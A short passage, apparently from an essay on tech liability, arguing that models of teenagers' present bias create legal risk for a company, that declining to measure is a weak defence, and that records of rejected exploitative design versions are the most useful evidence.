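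Such records carry a legal risk. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the company knew or should have known that its design was dangerous, and a well-fitted model of teenagers' present bias is good evidence that it knew. But refusing to measure is a poor defence, because a company can still be faulted for what it should have known, and the Commission faulted Meta for disregarding information it already had. The most useful record may be one showing that a version raised engagement but failed the exploitation check and was never launched.
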